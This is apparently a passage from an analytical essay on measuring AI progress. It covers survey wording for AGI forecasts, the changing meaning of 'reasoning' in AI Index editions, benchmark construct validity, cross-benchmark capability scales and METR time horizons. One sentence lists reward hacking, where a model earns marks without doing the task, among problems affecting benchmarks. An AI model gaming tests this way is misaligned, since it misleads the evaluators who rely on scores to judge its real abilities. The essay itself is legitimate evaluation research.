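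Other phrases in the task questions can change meaning too. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the "best resourced labs" could accomplish it within a year. Such labs had far more money and computing power in 2023 than in 2016, which should have made the predicted dates earlier. Another question is when AI will prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and "today" means a different year in each wave. If AI makes proofs easier to produce and journals become more selective, a machine will have to do better mathematics to meet the same description.

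The organisers could learn more by asking respondents whether AI can already do each task and, if not, what the best system still gets wrong. If those explanations changed between surveys, that would be direct evidence that the standard had changed. AI Impacts already asks people to think aloud while they test the survey, but this shows how they understand a question now, not how people understood it in 2016.

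### The survey that changed the definition

In 2019, between the first two waves, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences, using a more specific definition than Grace and her colleagues had. It replaced "every task" with more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and "human workers" with the median person paid to do the task in 2019. Experts no longer had to consider whether a single task that is hard to automate, such as comforting a child, would delay HLMI for decades.

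This change was arguably an improvement for a single survey. But AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues also changed many other questions, so much of their data is not directly comparable with that of 2016 or 2022. An earlier date could mean that experts had become more confident in AI or that the new standard was easier. Everyone in 2019 received the new wording, so that survey alone can't be used to separate the two explanations.

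The same problem affects a question about the long-run consequences of advanced AI. The median probability experts gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. The 2019 question was worded slightly differently, so the dip may come from the wording rather than from a change in experts' views.

Zhang and colleagues could have given the old and new questions to random halves of their sample, as the General Social Survey does. In 2022, AI Impacts tried something similar. It contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey, repeated the questions they had answered before and added some from 2019. The answers could help link the old and new questions, but they show only how the questions compared in 2022, after three more years of AI progress, and only among people willing to take part again.

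### A panel that will judge the answer

LEAP's organisers were more specific about what they meant by AGI. In April and May 2026 they surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), using the definition in the table, which takes professionals' performance in 2025 as the standard. However, a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

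Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. They did not directly forecast when a system would meet the definition. The median expert answered 80% and 2050.

The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the HLMI date of 2047, because it applies only if the panel does come to agree. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The median expert put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between these points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This is a rough estimate, since the medians may come from different experts.

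A panel's verdict gives the question a definite answer, even though no single test could establish that AGI exists. But future panelists will have to interpret the definition, and both their interpretation and the panel's membership may change. By 2045, some panelists may never have worked with a professional of 2025. Others may have watched machines meet one standard after another and become reluctant to call any machine AGI.

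A forecast under this rule therefore combines two predictions:

forecast year = year a system meets the definition + delay before the panel agrees

Suppose an expert expects such a system in 2035 and thinks the panel will take five years to recognise it, so she answers 2040. In the next survey she expects the system in 2032, but now thinks the panel will take eight years because its standards are rising. She answers 2040 again, and the results don't show that she now expects the system three years sooner. The delay could also be negative, if the panel accepts a system that falls short of the original definition. Asking both when the system will arrive and when the panel will recognise it would separate the two predictions.

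The panel's repeated question about AI's impact on society does not yet solve this problem. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered it in both 2025 and 2026 rated AI on a scale of technological importance rather than forecasting AGI. Among the experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level for AI by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. The scale includes historical examples, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Like vignettes, these give respondents something stable to compare AI with, since opinions about a technology like electricity are unlikely to have changed much in nine months.

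### The dispute over vote shares and probabilities

An earlier LEAP question led to a public argument about what such forecasts mean. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

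In November 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether she was barely confident or almost certain of that prediction.

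Suppose one expert is sure that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody will. Her average forecast of the vote share is also 25%, but the single most likely share is zero. The published figure doesn't show whether each expert gave an average or the most likely share.

One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that presenting the answers as probabilities was legitimate. The method relies on what forecasters call *intersubjective resolution*, in which a group's later judgement settles a question that has no objective answer. The author cited research on this method and noted that it lets organisers reward accurate forecasts, but agreed that the report should explain the method and state that the figures referred to the scenario that "best" matched reality.

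The defence works only under strong conditions. The expected vote share equals the probability of rapid progress if, for example, everyone chooses "rapid" when it happens and nobody does otherwise. Suppose instead that an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215

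or 21.5%, more than twice her probability. If she later decides that the panel will be stricter, and that only 5% will choose "rapid" when it hasn't happened, her answer falls to 12.5%. She is no less hopeful about AI than before.

The Institute later corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question also avoids the problem, because it asks for the probability of a majority verdict. The answer is a true probability, though it still concerns the panel's verdict rather than what machines will be able to do.

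People also read the scenarios very differently. The critic thought that even the "slow" one described something close to AGI. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The report's author replied that some people believed the slow scenario had already happened. If informed readers in 2025 disagreed this much about the same text, panelists in 2030 may well disagree too.

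For some short-term questions, the Institute can use a published measurement instead of a vote. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. By 8 May a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. No panel had to agree on what to call this result, although it depends on which tasks the testers chose.

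### An accountant in 2030

Tying the human standard to a date is supposed to keep it from changing as people get better tools. Suppose that in 2025 an accountant at the 90th percentile completes four tax returns a day without AI. In 2030, her successor completes ten a day with AI tools, and a machine working alone completes seven. All the returns are equally accurate.

Under LEAP's definition, the machine outperforms the accountant of 2025, so it passes on this task. Under the definition in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the answer depends on whether "human workers" have AI tools, because the machine beats a worker without them but loses to one who has them. If respondents include the tools, every improvement in AI also improves the workers that machines are compared with. Machines would then reach the standard only when a person could add nothing useful to their work, which might be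 much later.

The date therefore improves the definition, but it leaves several details unclear. Many professionals already used AI in 2025, and the definition does not exclude their tools. If an accountant in 2025 could complete eight tax returns a day with the AI she had then, a machine that completes seven would not meet the definition. The organisers should state which tools count.

Jobs change as well. By 2030, an accountant may spend most of her day checking returns that AI has prepared, a task that barely existed five years earlier. A panelist could leave this task out because the standard is performance in 2025, or include it because it has become part of the occupation. A fixed list would settle which tasks count, but it would resemble accountants' actual work less and less as the survey continued.

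The cost rule is also ambiguous, because the definition gives a year for professionals' performance but not for their pay. Suppose an accountant costs $400 a day in both 2025 and 2030, but completes four returns a day in 2025 and ten in 2030. Ignoring the cost of her tools, each return costs $100 in 2025 and $40 in 2030. The machine may cost up to five times as much, so the limit is $500 per return using the 2025 cost and $200 using the 2030 cost. A machine that costs $300 per return would count as AGI for a panelist who uses the 2025 limit, but would be too expensive for one who uses the 2030 limit. The Institute's 2025 question about scenarios avoided this problem by comparing the machine's cost with the salary of a 2025 professional, and the definition of AGI could do the same.

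## "Reasoning" as a label on AI tests

Makers of AI tests often use the word "reasoning" without defining it, whereas the organisers of the expert surveys wrote down what they meant by human-level machines. "Reasoning" has at least three meanings. It can mean getting right answers to certain kinds of problems, such as mathematics or logic puzzles, by any method. It can mean handling problems unlike any the system has seen before. Or it can mean working through a problem in written steps before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and other "reasoning models" do.

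A system can reason in one of these senses and not in another. In Blocksworld, a set of planning problems, a program has to stack blocks in a given order, moving one at a time. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives o1's success rate as 97.8% on the original problems and 52.8% on a version with the same logic but wording that hides what the problem is about. Llama 3.1 405B, an older kind of model from Meta, fell from 62.6% to 0.8%. Both models could get right answers, and o1 also worked through steps, but much of their success seems to have depended on recognising a familiar puzzle.

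LAMA, a conventional planning program, has the opposite profile. It searches systematically through possible states and writes no explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares it with GPT-5 on eight kinds of planning problem, with up to 45 tasks of each kind. Across all eight kinds, LAMA solved 204 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. On versions disguised with unfamiliar names, LAMA again solved 204, but GPT-5 solved only 152. However, LAMA can only attempt problems that somebody has already put into its formal language.

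### What the AI Index files under reasoning

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a section on reasoning in its technical performance chapter. The table shows where that section's main tests appear in three editions, beginning with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
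| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | General reasoning | General reasoning | General reasoning |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | General reasoning | General reasoning | General reasoning |
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | No entry | General reasoning | General reasoning (second version) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | No entry | General reasoning | General reasoning |
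| PlanBench (planning, including Blocksworld) | Mathematical reasoning | Planning, under reasoning | Planning, under reasoning |
| GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems) | Mathematical reasoning | Separate mathematics section | No entry |
| VCR (common-sense questions about images) | Visual reasoning | Image and video section | No entry |
| MoCa (moral judgements about stories) | Moral reasoning | No entry | No entry |
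| BigToM (what characters in a story believe) | Causal reasoning | No entry | No entry |

In 2024 the "reasoning" label covered tests on mathematics, morality, images and other people's beliefs. By 2026 it covered mainly difficult academic questions, abstract puzzles and planning, while mathematics had moved to a section on specific domains, alongside law, finance and software. Section headings are weak evidence of a change in meaning, because editors also rearrange material to make a report easier to read. The 2026 edition's overview chart still describes AIME, a mathematics competition, as a test of "mathematical reasoning".

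The 2025 edition defined general reasoning as reasoning across broad domains rather than specific ones. The 2026 edition defined it as solving unfamiliar problems without relying on domain knowledge or memorised patterns. Researchers who study response shift would call this change reconceptualization. GPQA fits the older definition better, because its questions require graduate-level knowledge of physics, chemistry or biology, but the 2026 edition kept it in the same category.

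These changes would distort any score for the whole category. Stanford HAI publishes no such score, but a reader who averaged the best results on the general reasoning tests in each edition would get 49%, 63% and 76%, which looks like steady progress of about 13 points a year. Only two of these tests, MMMU and GPQA, appear in all three editions. The best results on those two average 49%, 83% and 91%, so progress on them was much faster in the first year than in the second. The wider average hides this because the 2025 edition added Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model then scored 8.8%.

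### New puzzles with the same aim

ARC-AGI changed its tasks but kept its stated purpose. François Chollet introduced the test in 2019 to find out whether AI systems could generalise beyond their training. Each task has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few solved examples, usually coloured grids, and apply to a new case. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that children learn early, such as objects and simple arithmetic.

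On the ARC-AGI test, the best system scored 20% in 2020 and 33% four years later. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power than the test's $10,000 limit allowed. A second version of the test came out in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on it by February 2026. The difference between 75.7% and 84.6% does not measure progress, because the two versions contain different puzzles.

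New puzzles may have been the only way to keep measuring the same thing. Whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on what the solver has seen, and developers can train new models on puzzles that resemble the old ones. An unchanged test would gradually become a test of solving a known type of puzzle. Like the survey question about how many computers an office employs, it would measure something different even though its wording hadn't changed. The second version will gradually develop the same problem.

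The stated purpose is also broader than the tasks. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition notes that, despite its name, ARC-AGI tests a specific form of abstraction and pattern inference rather than general intelligence. The two versions could therefore share an aim but measure different abilities. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the same models do well on both.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

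Psychologists have a standard way to check whether two labels stand for different things. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that tests of the same concept should agree strongly with one another (*convergent validity*) and less strongly with tests of other concepts (*discriminant validity*). If two tests of shyness agree no better with each other than with a vocabulary test, either the tests or the concept of shyness behind them is flawed.

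Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 56 benchmarks on 53 language models. Seventeen concerned capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 concerned safety, such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests.

Because papers describe their benchmarks in different terms, Desai and colleagues had to assign the concepts themselves. They took a short description from the paper that introduced each benchmark and grouped similar descriptions. Where possible, they used the categories of HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks from Stanford. The reasoning group included GSM8K and questions from a law school admission test. It also included MATH, whose creators said it measured "problem-solving ability", and EntityMatching, which asks whether two database records describe the same thing.

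They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models scored little higher than the median one, and four on which the rankings seemed to depend on the format of the answers. The instructions for bAbI, one of the latter four, called for one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words. On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

For the remaining 48, they compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Summarisation benchmarks stood apart from the rest. Among the other capability benchmarks, pairs with the same label had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs with different labels. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark was typically as good a predictor of its rank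 on a knowledge benchmark as of its rank on another reasoning benchmark. The result was almost identical for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

The method can separate concepts that differ enough. Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise them for refusing harmless ones. The average correlation between the two groups of tests was −0.42. Many safety benchmarks also correlated poorly with others that had the same label, perhaps because a concept like bias covers several things.

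Desai and colleagues then compared answers to individual questions on 37 of the benchmarks, using the Rasch model from item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version with a single latent trait for each AI model and another with a separate trait for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a version gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

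| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

A pair with one reasoning benchmark and one knowledge benchmark gained slightly less from a second trait than a pair of reasoning benchmarks did. It should have gained more if reasoning and knowledge were clearly separate. The large gain for refusal and over-refusal is less surprising, partly because a single trait can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions.

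### The effect of the score format

Benchmarks can also agree because they score answers in the same way. Desai and colleagues examined this among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks into three formats, which were multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a reference, and free answers graded by another AI model. Sharing a format predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether an AI model graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

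This is weaker evidence about format than it appears, because only the refusal benchmarks in these three groups used an AI judge. Comparing judged with unjudged answers was therefore almost the same as comparing refusal benchmarks with the rest. The best evidence comes from the one refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions, whose rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks. That is only one case, but bias benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Gender and racial bias scores from the same benchmark agreed much better than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks.

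The test format also limited which sense of "reasoning" the study could examine. Models usually had at most five tokens (short pieces of text) to answer a multiple-choice question, and the instructions for MATH asked for only the final answer. Most models therefore had no room to write out intermediate steps, so the study shows little about whether an ability to work through such steps would be distinct from knowledge.

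### No distinct ability, or abilities that rise together

The capability labels did not separate, perhaps because "reasoning" does not name a distinct ability, or perhaps because it names one that improves along with knowledge in current models. Training a larger model on more text usually improves both.

A simple calculation shows why correlations alone can't decide between these explanations. Suppose two tests of the same ability have a correlation of *r*, and two different abilities have a correlation of ρ (rho) across the models. If all the tests are equally reliable, tests of different abilities will have a correlation of ρ*r*. The gap that should reveal the difference is

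r − ρr = r(1 − ρ)

If *r* is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, the gap is 0.30 and easy to see. If *r* stays the same but ρ is 0.95, the gap is only 0.03, so two separate abilities that rise almost together would look much like a single ability.

The sample makes this more likely. Its models with published sizes range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Comparing them is like comparing children aged 5 to 15. Height and vocabulary are different things, but taller children in that group tend to know more words because both increase with age. The correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age.

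Desai and colleagues suggest making a similar correction by removing the effect of general ability on all the benchmarks, then seeing what correlations remain. If reasoning benchmarks then correlated more strongly with one another than with knowledge benchmarks, that would support the idea that reasoning is a distinct ability. But if every benchmark depended equally on general ability, the correction would lower every correlation by the same amount and leave the comparison unchanged.

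A more informative experiment would be to give the same model the same questions twice, once with room to write intermediate steps and once without. If its scores rose on mathematics and planning but not on questions about isolated facts, the two groups of questions would differ in an important way: whether writing intermediate steps helps. One existing comparison suggests that the effect could be large. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reports that o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. However, these are different models, and the comparison also lacks their scores on a test of facts.

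The questions would have to separate the abilities too. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that a score is evidence of a capability only if the tester has a theory of what the capability consists of. It points out that a single question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, may require factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning. One approach it describes, the cognitive diagnostic model, lists the skills each question requires and allows for lucky guesses and for slips by test-takers who have the skills.

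Suppose a medical question requires both a fact and a deduction, and a model that lacks either has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. A model that can recall the fact but can't make the deduction will score 25% on such questions, and so will a model with the opposite weakness. To distinguish them, the test also needs some questions that require only the fact, and others that supply the fact and require only the deduction.

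The evidence suggests that each explanation is partly right. LAMA plans about as well as GPT-5 but has no general knowledge, so at least one ability that people call reasoning can exist without it. But the reasoning label in the 56-benchmark study covers tasks as different as algebra and matching database records, and there is little reason to think they all depend on one distinct ability. An average of those benchmarks is better described as a measure of general performance on such tasks than as a measure of reasoning.

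### Does the standard keep moving?

AI researchers have long complained, usually citing chess, that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. They are sometimes right, but they don't distinguish between dropping a test because every leading model passes it and denying that passing it ever showed anything.

The AI Index has mostly done the former. AI surpassed people in 2020 on VQA, a test that asks questions about images, and the 2024 edition dropped it because leading models' scores had stopped improving much. But the 2026 edition's overview chart still includes it, under the label "visual reasoning". Whether a test stayed in the reasoning section didn't depend only on whether machines had mastered it. GPQA stayed after models overtook human experts, while MoCa disappeared even though no model had fully matched people's moral judgements.

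Humanity's Last Exam comes closer to defining reasoning as whatever machines can't yet do. Its designers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if any of them answered correctly. This is a sensible way to make a test that stays useful for a while. The best score had risen from 8.8% to 38.3% by the 2026 edition, but the low early scores are weak evidence of how well models reasoned in general, because the designers had chosen questions that models got wrong.

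Anyone withdrawing credit for a test that machines have passed should show that the machines could have used a shortcut, a method that works on the test but fails on other problems requiring the same ability. The disguised Blocksworld problems provide this evidence, because a program that understood the puzzle's rules should still be able to apply them when the words change, as LAMA does. The drop in o1's score therefore justifies giving it less credit for its original 97.8%. It would be fairer to test people on the disguised problems too, since they might also find the strange wording confusing.

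The same benchmark also illustrates how a standard could move. On problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1 solved only 23.6%. A critic who once accepted short plans as evidence of planning might now say that only long ones count. The low score shows a real limit that matters for anyone using o1 to make long plans, but it doesn't show that o1 solved the short problems by a shortcut.

Faulty questions are another good reason to revise a test, though it can be hard to tell how many there are. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition puts the share of invalid questions in GSM8K at 42%. However, the label on its chart, "Precision@50", normally refers to the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that prove to be faulty. If the 42% is that share, the share in the whole test could be far lower.

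Critics should set a stricter standard before they see the result, just as researchers should decide to drop a survey item before they see the result. PlanBench set such a standard by publishing disguised Blocksworld problems before o1 existed.

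## Joining successive AI benchmarks into one series

Testers have to replace AI benchmarks every few years, whatever the benchmarks measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write that most benchmarks *saturate* within years or even months, meaning that the leading models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses a strict definition, under which a benchmark saturates once half of the top tenth of models score within five percentage points of full marks. By that definition, 3 of 64 benchmarks had saturated: HellaSwag (a test of common sense) in 2023, the hardest questions from MATH in 2025, and a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition in 2026. With a ten-point margin, six had saturated.

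Benchmark questions also leak when researchers test models on them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark questions to models this way within a year. Some benchmarks also turn out to contain mistakes or reward the wrong thing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists events that affected several well-known benchmarks, including corrections, leaks and reward hacking, where a model earns marks without doing the task.

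Each replacement breaks the series, but models that have taken both the old test and the new one can link the two.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Suppose model A scored 40% on an old benchmark. Model B scored 80% on it and 30% on its replacement, and model C was tested only on the replacement and scored 70%. A and C have no test in common, but each can be compared with B.

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Epoch AI, make the connection with this formula:

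score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula has the same form as the item response formula, with a whole benchmark in place of an item. If α is 1 for both benchmarks and the old one has a difficulty of 0, model A's capability is −0.41 and model B's is 1.39. For model B to score only 30% on the replacement, the replacement's difficulty must be 2.23, which puts model C's capability at 3.08. The formula then predicts that model C would score about 96% on the old benchmark.

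If only one model has been scored on both benchmarks, the value of α for the new benchmark is a guess, so linking them properly takes several shared models. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The formula doesn't include time, but the estimated capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

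As in item response theory, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The size of the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a regularly updated version of the same statistical model, instead fixes the scores of two AI models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (the latter value as reported by Gringras and Salahshoor). These two scores determine both the zero and the unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius.

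### What a single number assumes

The formula assumes that a single capability explains each model's scores on all tests, including those of common sense, mathematics and programming. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true and chose it for simplicity. The formula works fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

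The exceptions differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were aiming for different abilities.

Differences like these matter more for comparisons over time than for comparisons between developers. Suppose an old benchmark tests general knowledge and its replacement tests programming, and models that score 60% on the first usually score 20% on the second. A developer then trains a model intensively on programming, and the model scores 60% on the replacement, though its general knowledge hasn't improved. If the model is tested only on the replacement, the index will show a large gain in capability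 and predict a much higher score on the old test than the model would get. Nobody will notice the error unless someone runs the old test, which testers seldom do once it has become too easy for newer models.

Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. The WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so Epoch could have missed a real acceleration. But if progress did speed up only in some areas, how fast the index rises depends on which benchmarks it includes.

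Many conclusions about AI progress depend on distances along such a scale. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is about five times as long as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast on the Epoch index since October 2025 as before (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Both comparisons assume that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

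Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks, at the top of the scale, are probably too high. Most models score near zero on these benchmarks, and a score near zero gives little information about how far a model is from succeeding.

### A test of the anchors

Zhu's attempt to measure how fast the price of AI was falling also tested how much a linked scale depends on its anchors. The obvious method is to follow each model's price from month to month. It shows a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price. Counting that as a price cut requires measuring how much better the new model is.

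Zhu therefore built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, using nearly the same formula as Ho and colleagues. Ten benchmarks serve as anchors. Each has at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later models, and still distinguishes stronger from weaker models among the later ones. Zhu first estimated the anchors' difficulties, then held them fixed while estimating everything else. This makes the link between generations explicit, but any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale.

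If a benchmark's questions have leaked into training data, newer models will do better on it than their scores elsewhere would predict. Zhu had planned to look for this by comparing models released before and after each benchmark came out, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models, so they couldn't be tested this way. A second test compared models by year of release, with an adjustment for scores near the ceiling. Of the nine anchors it could assess, six behaved differently for different release years: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

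Leaks are one plausible cause of this drift, though models from different years also differ in other ways. The test is also circular, like any search for drifting anchors. If most of the ten drifted together, some of the stable ones could appear to have drifted instead.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices changed a great deal. The table shows the annual fall in the logarithm of the price, with the equivalent percentage in brackets, under three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's estimated capability.

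| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

*Regression calibration* moves each uncertain estimate towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, moving the least certain ones furthest. *Point estimates* treat every capability as exactly known. *Plausible values*, the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, repeats the analysis with capabilities drawn at random from the range consistent with each model's scores. With plausible values, the effect of removing the anchors is smaller, and its 95% interval includes zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

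In every version, the price at constant quality fell several times as fast as the 7% from the simple method. Without the six anchors, however, two of the three intervals include the possibility of no fall. The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction.

### Why the order survives and the spacing does not

Two scales can rank every model in the same order but lead to different conclusions about prices. In an invented example, model A costs $2 in January and the better model B costs $4. In July, a developer releases model C, which is better than both, for $4.

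| | Price | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | $4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | $4 | 3 | 4 |

Both scales rank the models A, B, C and put C one unit above B. On the first scale, January's prices double with each unit of capability, so a model as good as C would have cost $8 in January. C sells for $4, which is a 50% price cut. On the second scale, January's prices double every two units, so a model one unit above B would have cost about $5.66, and the cut is only 29%.

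Much the same happened in Zhu's data. The calculation for each period is

change in adjusted price = change in average price − β × change in average capability

where prices are in logarithms and β is how much more buyers pay for a unit of capability. The average price rose by 0.07 a year on either scale. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.45 standard deviations over the whole period with all ten anchors and by 1.53 without the six, so that hardly changed either. But under regression calibration the typical value of β fell from 0.82 to 0.43. The second term fell from 0.82 a year to 0.43, and the estimated price decline fell with it.

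A rank correlation can't detect this, because stretching one part of a scale and squeezing another doesn't change the order of the models. Such stretching happens easily near the ceiling. On the logistic curve that both Zhu and Epoch use, a rise from 95% to 98% counts for more than twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. If a model gained those three points from leaked questions, its estimated lead over the models below it could grow considerably without changing its rank.

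The new spacing may not be correct. The four remaining anchors are two mathematics tests, WeirdML and METR's software tasks, whereas most of the six that Zhu removed test general knowledge or common sense. The second scale may therefore measure a somewhat different construct, besides having fewer leaks. Zhu also notes that the exclusion list came from the same audit, so the change in the price index can't confirm that the six anchors were faulty.

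Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always mean the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. A claim that progress is speeding up needs such units. Zhu's result supports this objection but doesn't show that measuring acceleration is hopeless. It also provides a simple check on any reported speed of progress, which is to remove the doubtful anchors and see whether the speed changes. Checking only whether the ranking changes is not enough. For instance, Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch index, but that is little evidence that the two would agree about an acceleration.

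### Measuring tasks in human time

METR tries to avoid arbitrary units by expressing capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. An AI system with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people four hours in minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. The current version of the benchmark has 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a small model. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts each task several times,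 and a program marks each try as a success or a failure.

For each AI, METR fits a curve to the results, which a METR research note from March 2026 gives in a form equivalent to

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the AI's time horizon, and β is how quickly the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If h is four hours and β is 1, the AI has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 33% on an eight-hour task, so its *80% time horizon* is one hour. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

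Because two numbers determine the whole curve, results at one end affect estimates at the other. METR (2026) notes that doing better on very hard tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes shallower. In the March note, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Changing all those failures to successes lowered the horizon to 9 hours, even though the AI's record was now strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply through the long ones.

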